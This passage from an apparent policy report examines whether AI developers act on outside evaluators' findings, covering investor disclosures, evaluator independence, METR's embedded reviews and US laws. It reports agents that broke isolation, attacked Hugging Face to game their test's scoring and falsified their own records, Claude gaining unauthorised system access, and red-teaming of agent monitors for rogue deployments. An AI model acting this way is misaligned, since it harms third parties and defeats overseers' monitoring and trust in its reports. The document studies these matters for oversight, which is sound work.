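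Researchers could test the premise with the same 75 system cards. For each outside evaluation, they would record whether the result was adverse, whether the card names a change the developer made in response, and whether the card says the result delayed or restricted the release. Delays or restrictions would probably be the rarest of these, since even OpenAI gave no example of one in its post on external testing.

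### Disclosures to investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have a stronger reason to disclose problems because they must tell investors about material risks (those a reasonable investor would consider important) and may face legal liability for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies' SEC filings covered the harms that AI systems later caused.

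The dataset contains 9,001 incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 organisations that provide or use AI systems. Two language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels closely matched a human coder's. For 1,901 incidents, the dataset includes filings from both before and after the event.

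| When the filings disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

The "only after" and "neither" rows are the most useful here because they show how companies reacted to something they had not already disclosed. Of those 1,049 incidents, 99 (9.4%) led to a disclosure in the next round of filings. Companies reported fewer than 2% of all the matched incidents themselves. New disclosures were therefore uncommon, even when someone had already suffered harm and the company had a legal duty to keep investors informed.

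Filings covered the types of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information ecosystem. In one incident, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company disclosed no matching risk in its filings before or after the incident. The news outlets bore the loss, and the rules require companies to disclose such a loss only if it matters to investors.

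The same reasoning applies to many of the dangers that outside evaluators report. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the harm falls on people who have no connection with the developer. A finding like that would reach investors only if the company expected it to lead to lawsuits, fines or lost sales.

Allmendinger and colleagues didn't study outside evaluations, though, and their sample includes many companies that use AI but don't develop it. The result also depends on how finely they sorted the risks. If they had counted any disclosed AI harm as a match, the share that companies never disclosed would have fallen from 50% to 26%. But almost half of the valid matches were based on a general sentence about the company's AI, so the finer method was already fairly generous.

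### Who pays the evaluators

These counts all depend on someone making a finding and publishing it, and an evaluator's funding can affect both. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced funding for the visible outside evaluators to a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce, and some evaluators received funding from developers they helped evaluate.

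Developers can support outside testers with free services as well as cash. METR states on its website that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have provided it with access and tokens. The tokens are valuable because long agent tests can use many millions of them. Charities fund other work, including some that governments rely on. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic funder, gave Apart Research $200,000 for a task force to produce measures of AI manipulation for the European Union's AI Office.

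Relying on a few funders makes the field fragile, even if it doesn't bias the evaluations. If one foundation supports ten evaluators and changes its priorities, all ten may have to drop the same research. Tech Policy Press's *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. This would weaken the link between a company's payment and its own results. But under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, which is the companies' association, would convene the founding members, so someone else would need to choose the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to handle accreditation and funding.

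### The dispute over independence

The most detailed recent criticism is the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), which examines the AI Evaluator Forum, whose 12 member organisations include METR and Transluce. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that fund the evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one member, Guidelight, previously worked as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and at a philanthropic organisation.

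Bak-Coleman then applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if a conflict were fully disclosed. He asks readers to imagine the same connections with BP and Shell in place of the AI companies. The comparison is good because most people would want to know if an oil company's investors were also funding the group that assessed its pollution.

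His argument is about the structure of the field, and he doesn't claim to show that anyone softened a finding. He says he used AI extensively to build his diagram of connections. Even if every connection it shows is real, a former adviser and a major donor may have very different amounts of influence. People who understand how a frontier model is built have often worked for a company that builds one, so the field would lose much of its expertise if former employees were banned.

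The direction of any bias is also unclear. An investor with a stake in a developer might prefer mild findings, but Bak-Coleman says much of the money comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with existential risks from AI. Those funders might favour evaluators who find serious dangers. If they do, some of the Belfer Center's 154 findings without a documented response may have been weaker than they looked, and the companies may have been right to do little about them.

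People involved with the Forum answered by pointing him to AEF-1, its conditions for independent evaluations. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, which published this standard and checklist in December 2025. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes several of its provisions, including that the company under evaluation must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and that the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the work.

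His best objection is that the checklist question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last week, or has an offer to start there next month, can honestly answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman gives examples of this gap in practice. METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment even though a member of its team assessing Anthropic was discussing a job there. Another METR researcher, who had recently left OpenAI, contributed to a report evaluating the company, but METR didn't mention the earlier job in its AEF-1 checklist for that report. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so METR apparently told readers about a conflict that the question didn't cover, which is to its credit. But a standard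 shouldn't depend on evaluators volunteering more than it requires, and the Forum could easily add questions about recent work and job offers.

The objection about competitors is a fair criticism of AEF-1's wording, which bars control by the company under evaluation but not by its rivals, although the evaluator must disclose a rival's shareholding. The example of Goodfire is less convincing. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI, but Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the stake.

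The AI Evaluator Forum partly closes this gap in a later letter. It asks that evaluators who work inside companies not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, including rivals, or have other significant business with them. That wording might still allow a small shareholding. The letter makes requests of companies, so it doesn't amend AEF-1.

Bak-Coleman also alleges that the checklist has no specific question about some family and donor ties. In his hypothetical example, an evaluator has given his shares to his sister, and their father both invests in the company and funds the evaluator. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts seems to cover this. But people tend to treat a checklist as complete, so someone who answered every question truthfully might not think to mention a sister's shares.

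Evaluators' dependence on future access is a harder problem, because disclosure can't remove it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes independent evaluation as reliant on the goodwill of a small group of companies. An evaluator that wants access to a company's next model has a reason to be tactful about the current one. Anthropic's decision not to submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI may have had nothing to do with the institute's report on Mythos 5, but other evaluators could easily conclude from it that what they publish may affect their future access.

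This kind of tact could make companies look more responsive than they are. Suppose Harrow, the invented evaluator from earlier, has 20 serious findings about Larkfield. Larkfield would respond properly to four of the ten mildest and none of the ten harshest, a rate of 20%. If Harrow left out the ten harshest to protect its access, the published rate would be 40%.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a property of the whole arrangement, not just of the evaluator. Its questions include who defines the harms and the scoring, who controls the computing power and access, and whether participants can publish, repeat and continue the evaluation. It recommends written access terms that last several years. These would help more than another disclosure form, because an evaluator guaranteed access for three years risks much less by publishing a harsh report in the first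 year.

### Unreported and uneven tests

A count of documents misses any test that nobody mentions. Chinese developers may have tested many of the 813 models privately, as China Economic Review notes. An American developer could commission ten outside evaluations and cite only the four most favourable, and its system card would look better than one from a company that commissioned three and cited all three. If developers had to register each evaluation before it began, readers would at least know that six results were missing.

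Counts are also a poor measure of quality. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluation reports give six types of information: who the auditor was, what the evaluation covered, its methods, the resources and access available, how the auditor protected the integrity of the process, and how others can review the work. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a reassuring result came from a good safeguard or from a short test with a small budget.

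Rewarding companies for the number of tests they report could make the documents less informative. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, after the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to disclose cybersecurity risks whether or not they were particularly exposed to them, and the link between those disclosures and later breaches weakened. If regulators counted the outside evaluations in system cards, a developer could respond by adding many easy ones.

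## What evaluators with confidential access report

Some evaluators can see tests and fixes that never appear in a company's documents. During 2026, METR tested developers' unreleased models, reviewed the developers' own risk assessments, and investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company. It learned of several fixes that someone searching company announcements would probably have missed. But the developers had a say in what METR could publish, so readers have to take some of its conclusions on trust.

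### Access to a model and access to a company

Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, black-box, grey-box and white-box, which describe how much of a model an evaluator can see. The level of access matters for testing what a model can do, and OpenAI's playbook showed that the test's budget matters too. But even an evaluator who could inspect every number inside a model would need access to the company that developed it to know whether the company had repaired the system that monitors the model.

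In an embedded assessment, evaluators get this wider access, usually by working in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that they have the same access to internal systems, documents and staff as employees doing similar work. A developer that refused a request for further access would have to give a specific reason.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier, announces that an AI monitor checks everything its internal agents do. Nobody can test this claim from a customer account. An embedded evaluator could compare the list of running agents with the monitor's logs, discover that one team's agents bypass the monitor, and ask an engineer why. She could also check a month later whether Larkfield had fixed the problem, even if it had announced nothing.

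Evaluators who work on site will come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, vetting them, and limiting what they can take off site. With these controls, a developer can show them systems that it would never send to an outside office. But evaluators can't show others a document that they aren't allowed to take out of the building.

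### Agents inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI will act against their developers' intentions. All four companies took part voluntarily. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own announcement, they let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence about how well the companies could control their agents.

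METR organised its findings under means, motive and opportunity. The main conclusion of its *Progress Report* (2026) was that the companies' own agents could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without any human knowing, and plausibly had a motive to do so. METR did not report finding a rogue deployment.

The work included the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its agents. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes his task as imagining he was an evil version of Claude and working out how to start a rogue deployment without getting caught. He found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about.

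According to 4o4 AI's summary of METR's post on the exercise, some of these weaknesses have since been patched. METR thought none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. METR also gave Anthropic examples of covert attacks to help it improve its monitoring.

The Belfer Center's method could easily miss a response like this, because the news of the patches came from METR. But METR said only that "some" weaknesses were patched, which is too vague to show what share Anthropic fixed. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while only some of METR's staff received even a redacted version.

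The responses of Google, Meta and OpenAI are harder to trace. The main conclusion is about AI companies as a group, so no single company has to answer for it. METR also gave each company a private report, and the companies could keep any resulting fixes private too.

### Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, documents in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These reviews show how a company responds when an outsider criticises its reasoning instead of its software.

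The practice began with a trial in 2025. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible, and gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of that argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that both organisations revised their documents during the process. The same happened with the report on Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed versions from 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later one.

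METR's May review is the easiest to follow, because METR released its assessment both before and after Anthropic's planned changes. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey about the model's use inside the company. METR (2026) thought the survey was little evidence of the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

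More fundamentally, METR objected that a model could greatly speed up AI research long before it could do all of the work, and that Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger from that intermediate stage. METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and finer answer options, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

If METR had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of what it had learned since the model's release. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so.

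After Anthropic's changes, the updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still finds that Anthropic's report does not adequately support its conclusion. Outside criticism apparently improved the report but did not fix the main weakness in its argument.

It is less clear whether Anthropic followed the advice about the survey. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to its safety framework since the previous report, including a new threshold for automated AI research and new rules on redactions and outside review. METR had been working on these subjects, but Anthropic may have made the changes for other reasons.

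### The October and November reviews

METR reviewed the August report in two parts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

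Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is very direct evidence for the value of confidential access, because a careful reader of the public version would have come away with too favourable a view of the monitoring.

The review was still fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the company's evidence but not collect their own. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

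For the second part, METR had much better access, including a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But it thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

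That disagreement could matter more than the agreement, because a company's precautions depend on which thresholds it acknowledges its models have crossed. METR could publish its doubts but could not make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed.

In all three reviews from May onwards, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk but disputed some of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic therefore never had to choose between following METR's advice and releasing a model. The reviews are good evidence that the company will hear criticism and allow its publication, but little evidence of what it would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

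### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skill. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it.

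OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on site. They ended up making three visits, with more data each time.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | What METR could say |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 280 | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | A better account, based on roughly 30% of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete account, based on a bit over 90% of the message board activity |

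The extra visits are the clearest case of a developer acting on an evaluator's criticism. After the first visit, METR asked for broader data but offered to continue without it, as long as it could describe in its report what was missing. OpenAI chose to continue because it expected the full set to take much longer to assemble. In its next draft, METR warned that it might have missed important events. OpenAI repeated METR's calculation on a larger sample, confirmed that most of the activity was missing, and invited METR back to examine a fuller set.

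METR's investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. They estimated that this had happened in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case they saw was a small test. If METR had published after its second visit, its account of the agents' deception would have been less complete, and METR wouldn't have known what was missing.

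METR's right to describe the gaps may have helped it get the data. A company that expects to read "we saw a minority of the evidence" in a public report has a good reason to supply the rest. OpenAI was also still investigating the incident and wanted to understand it, which may have been important too.

Even the final version has important limits. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, and couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR acknowledged that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and that it might have misled the investigators without their noticing.

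METR and OpenAI also agreed on seven questions and excluded everything else, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs would be effective. The day before, METR had called for much broader investigations. According to The Decoder, it wanted independent researchers to trace such behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's countermeasures would address them, which could take weeks or months. The six-day investigation gives a detailed account of what the agents did, but it can't show whether OpenAI fixed the underlying problem.

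### Repairs made inside the companies

OpenAI did receive outside criticism of its safeguards that summer. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe spending three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, finding a number of new weaknesses, and giving the company a 61-page report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

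This statement is stronger than METR's about Anthropic because it covers every weakness of a particular kind, but the evidence for it is weaker in one respect because it comes from the developer. No one has published a retest in either case showing that the old attacks no longer work.

METR's work also helped uncover an incident before METR had found anything itself. In July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering material to share with METR.

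Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and identified only the same four incidents as serious. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

Anthropic found a fourth incident because it had to prepare its records for someone else to read. No outsider had reported the incident, so a count of how companies respond to findings would leave it out. If preparing for review often has this effect, confidential reviews may improve safety in ways that even a complete list of evaluators' findings would not capture.

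### Who controls publication

METR worked under different terms each time. The table shows what the developer could block and what it kept out of METR's published report.

| METR's work | What the developer could do | What stayed out of print |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, covering February and March | Approve or withhold non-public evidence | Nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it |
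| Investigation of OpenAI's agents, August | Redact non-public information | Some technical details, and most of the direct quotations from agents' reasoning |
| Review of Anthropic's case on misalignment, October | Veto the whole review or redact any part | Nothing |
| Assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, November | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

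The developer's formal power was a poor predictor of how much readers saw. In October, Anthropic could have blocked the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In November, METR had better access and could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that mattered most.

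Anthropic said these redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable because the assessment was about how much AI accelerates Anthropic's own research, and a detailed explanation of what worked would be valuable to a competitor. For the same reason, redactions are likely to be heaviest where evaluators have learned the most.

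METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its own findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what the missing evidence concerns, though they can't examine it. METR added that much of this missing evidence was open to more than one interpretation, which makes its absence more frustrating, because another expert might have read it differently.

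Control over publication can influence an evaluator even when the developer deletes nothing. In the Hugging Face report, METR says it knew that a harsh investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. It acknowledges that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its main claims. METR deserves credit for a candour few organisations would show, but its admission confirms that dependence on future access affects what evaluators write.

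### The promises of autumn 2026

The developers have since promised more access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar commitment, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

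Anthropic began to carry out its promise on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access for a team from METR and named two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would show that material to outsiders and let them publish their evidence and conclusions.

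Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic cannot veto what the six-member METR team publishes, which is a clear improvement on the terms of the October review. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The redacted November assessment illustrates her second point, since outsiders cannot repeat an analysis of evidence they haven't seen.

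The bluntest criticism comes from SE Gyges (2026), who argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, is too small, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. That comparison makes the new arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank can't remove its supervisor.

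Gyges is right that METR has no authority over Anthropic. Anthropic made its commitment unilaterally and could abandon it the same way, and METR can't order a repair or delay a release. But the arrangement still achieves something. Under weaker terms than these, Anthropic patched weaknesses and found a fourth incident, even though METR couldn't compel it to. METR can help a company that wants to find its own mistakes, but it offers much less protection against one that wants to hide them.

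Voluntary access also leaves out companies that don't offer it. METR lists 15 reports on its model evaluations since 2023, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. Outsiders can evaluate such models quite thoroughly when the weights are public, but they can't see how the developer monitors its agents or what it does with an evaluator's report.

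*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes terms that would make the new commitments harder to weaken. Evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly, listing any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's reply. The developer would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt, with a plan, and report on its progress. Serious disagreements could go to the board and eventually to a government body.

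Of these, the duty to reply is the most relevant to the Belfer Center's findings. A company could still reject a recommendation, but it would have to do so in public.

### What readers have to take on trust

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just their judgements. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify cleanly. She thinks the field first needs more concrete evidence about what companies do and how well it works. Publishing this evidence would let other developers copy good methods, bring in scientists who don't profit from faster progress, and let everyone judge whether the evaluators are any good.

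A numerical example illustrates her last point. Suppose a reader initially thinks Larkfield's monitoring is equally likely to be adequate or inadequate, and then Harrow, the invented evaluator, announces its verdict without the evidence. A strict Harrow is right 90% of the time, whether the monitoring is adequate or not. A tactful Harrow also approves adequate monitoring 90% of the time, but it approves inadequate monitoring 60% of the time because it wants to be invited back.

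| Harrow's verdict | Chance it is right if Harrow is strict | Chance it is right if Harrow is tactful |
|---|---|---|
| The monitoring is adequate | 90% | 60% |
| The monitoring is inadequate | 90% | 80% |

Tact reduces the reliability of an evaluator's praise much more than that of its criticism. A reader who doesn't know which kind of evaluator Harrow is should be wary of its approval but can take its complaints quite seriously. By the same reasoning, METR's judgement that Anthropic's report was "far from adequate" deserves more confidence than its agreement that the risk was low, especially as Anthropic could have vetoed the review. If an evaluator were inclined to exaggerate dangers, its criticism would be less reliable than its praise.

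Published evidence lets readers work out which kind of evaluator they are dealing with, and the Hugging Face report comes fairly close to providing enough of it. METR explained its methods at length and described mistakes its AI assistants had made, but did not release its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader's interpretation of the report is "about as good as mine", which nobody could say about the November assessment.

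Cotra's argument is harder to apply when a competitor could use the evidence to build more powerful models, or an attacker could use it to get past a safeguard. More access won't remove that problem. But most of the facts needed to judge whether companies act on outside findings, such as the dates of reports, fixes and retests, are much less sensitive.

Reviewers with confidential access have not yet collected those facts systematically. METR examined internal agents, one major incident and Anthropic's arguments about risk. It did not check the Belfer Center's 154 findings without a documented response, so its work can't show what share of fixes developers leave unpublished. The METR team now at Anthropic could check Anthropic's share of those findings and publish only how many the company had fixed, rejected or left open. Anthropic would have trouble arguing that those counts could help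 a competitor.

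## What governments did with the findings

METR can't order a company to fix anything, but a government can pass a law giving itself that power. The Belfer Center documented some official use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action. The study's abstract doesn't identify that case, which would be worth examining closely.

Like the figures for companies, these exclude anything that was not made public. An official who reads an evaluation and privately asks the developer to fix the flaw leaves no public record, and neither does an intelligence agency that uses a finding in classified work. Binding action is harder to hide because the company usually has a right to challenge it, so the count of one is probably more accurate than the count of 40.

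### Citations, hearings and orders

Government uses of a finding range from a passing citation to a binding order to a company. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, cites a state report on frontier AI and testimony from hearings among its reasons for legislating. Lawmakers took both as signs that models were becoming capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. Such a citation helps justify a law, but it doesn't require anyone to address a particular flaw in a particular model.

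At a 2025 hearing, Representative Haley Stevens asked Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about the company's tests of DeepSeek's R1 model and what Congress should do about foreign models without safeguards. Clark recommended strengthening CAISI's ability to test all frontier systems before widespread deployment. DeepSeek, which trained R1, did not have to respond. The Belfer Center's count probably excludes this exchange because it covers reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, not from rival developers.

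A government can also decide in advance what it will do in response to a test result. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, sets up a classified test of models' hacking ability. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates models that reach a classified threshold as "covered frontier models". The government then asks developers that have chosen to take part for access to those models for up to 30 days before they release them to selected "trusted partners".

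A procurement rule or an enforceable order would be stronger. Take Calloway, the invented developer whose retraining service lets customers strip a model's safeguards. A procurement rule could forbid public agencies to buy from Calloway until it closes the loophole, but the rule would bind only the agencies, and Calloway could choose to lose their business instead. An order could compel Calloway to close the loophole within 30 days and fine it if it didn't.

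### Tests that nobody has to act on

Some critics of evaluations would find the Belfer Center's figures unsurprising. They argue that a test makes people safer only if a bad result changes what somebody does, and that evaluators have mostly worked without rules requiring outside audits or action after a worrying result. They think the money and talent spent on evaluations would have done more good in a campaign for such rules.

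Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that he didn't expect the results of companies' own tests to have much effect in practice on safeguards or on decisions about training and release. He acknowledged that the results might inform governments, but didn't really see that happening.

The critics' more serious charge is that outside evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong party. They say that if a technology might cause a catastrophe, its developer should have to show that it is safe, whereas outside evaluation assumes the company may go ahead unless someone else demonstrates a danger. Evaluators such as UK AISI don't claim that a clean result proves a model safe, but a company can still present one as reassurance.

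A hypothetical example with invented numbers separates these two complaints. Suppose developers want to release 100 models, 50 of which have a dangerous flaw. Evaluators find the flaw in 30 of those 50 and raise no false alarms. Suppose that if developers had to prove safety instead, the regulator would wrongly approve 5 dangerous models and wrongly hold back 15 sound ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Sound models held back |
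|---|---|---|
| Developers may ignore findings, and do | 50 | 0 |
| A serious finding blocks release | 20 | 0 |
| The developer must prove the model safe | 5 | 15 |

Making findings binding stops 30 dangerous releases, so the critics are right that much of a test's value depends on what follows it. Moving the burden of proof stops another 15 but also delays 15 sound models. Those delays would not be justified for a chatbot that sometimes gives poor tax advice, but they probably would be for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

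It is less clear that evaluators moved the burden of proof. Companies could already release a model without proving anything before evaluators existed, though evaluations may have made this look more respectable.

The usual reply to the critics is that findings build the case for rules, and that rules need people who can carry out the tests. Good evidence supports the second claim. In 2025, a California Assembly committee analysis described a version of SB 53 that would have required annual audits, but only from 2030, to give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The shortage of evaluators was thus a reason to delay requiring audits. Two of the bills before Congress would also rely on independent organisations to do the testing.

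The evidence that findings persuade lawmakers is more mixed. In *I do admit, it’s not obvious developing this is helping?*, Holly Elmore argues that people know too little about frontier AI for scientific results to be enough on their own, so results have to come with policies and enforcement. Jim Babcock replies that evaluations also help experts understand what is going on, which is true but a more modest purpose than changing the law.

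Events in 2026 partly support Elmore. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, called for binding standards and mandatory, independent audits, citing whistleblowers' accounts and that summer's incidents with AI agents. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff also cited agents that had escaped their developers' control and called for a law requiring independent monitors at every company. He introduced a bill less than three months later.

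The best-known of those incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, happened during tests of hacking ability. Evaluation helped put regulation on the agenda, but partly because some tests went badly wrong. An ordinary jailbreak report would have been much easier for Congress to overlook.

### What developers must do after a finding

No law or order in the table below gives an evaluator a general right to an answer from the developer.

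| Law or order | Outside testing | Reply to the evaluator | Repair by a deadline | Retest | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Optional, but the framework must describe the developer's approach | No | No | No | Summary of risk assessments and evaluators' role, at release |
| New York, RAISE Act | Optional | No | No | No | Similar to California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | No | No | Only through the next annual audit | High-level summary of the audit within 30 days |
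| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Expected of the Code's signatories, with exceptions | No | No fixed deadline, but the European Commission can demand measures | Not automatic | Limited summaries |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary government test | No | No | No | The test and its threshold are classified |

A developer can comply with SB 53 while doing little outside testing. Suppose the law applies to Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier, because it earns more than $500 million a year and trained its model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Larkfield must describe in its framework its approach to using third parties, but the law sets no minimum amount of outside testing. When it releases the model, it must summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework, give the results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part.

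If the Harrow Group tested the model as part of those assessments, Larkfield would have to summarise what Harrow found. If Harrow tested it from an ordinary account a month after release, Larkfield would not have to publish anything until it released a new or substantially modified model. Larkfield would not have to fix the flaw or let Harrow check the repair in either case.

The California law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Larkfield announced that it had eliminated the flaw while knowing that the model still helped with 22 of Harrow's 50 requests, it could be breaking the law, a risk it would avoid by saying nothing. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but a cautious lawyer might still see the rule as another reason to keep quiet.

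The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duties further. It covers only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and that arise in certain ways, such as through expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. The bombing plans that GAO obtained from AI platforms would probably fall outside the definition, because they involved a different type of weapon and GAO noted that the information wasn't new.

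New York's RAISE Act follows much the same approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing one regulatory template, with only Illinois adding a mandatory audit.

### Reporting an incident and answering an evaluator

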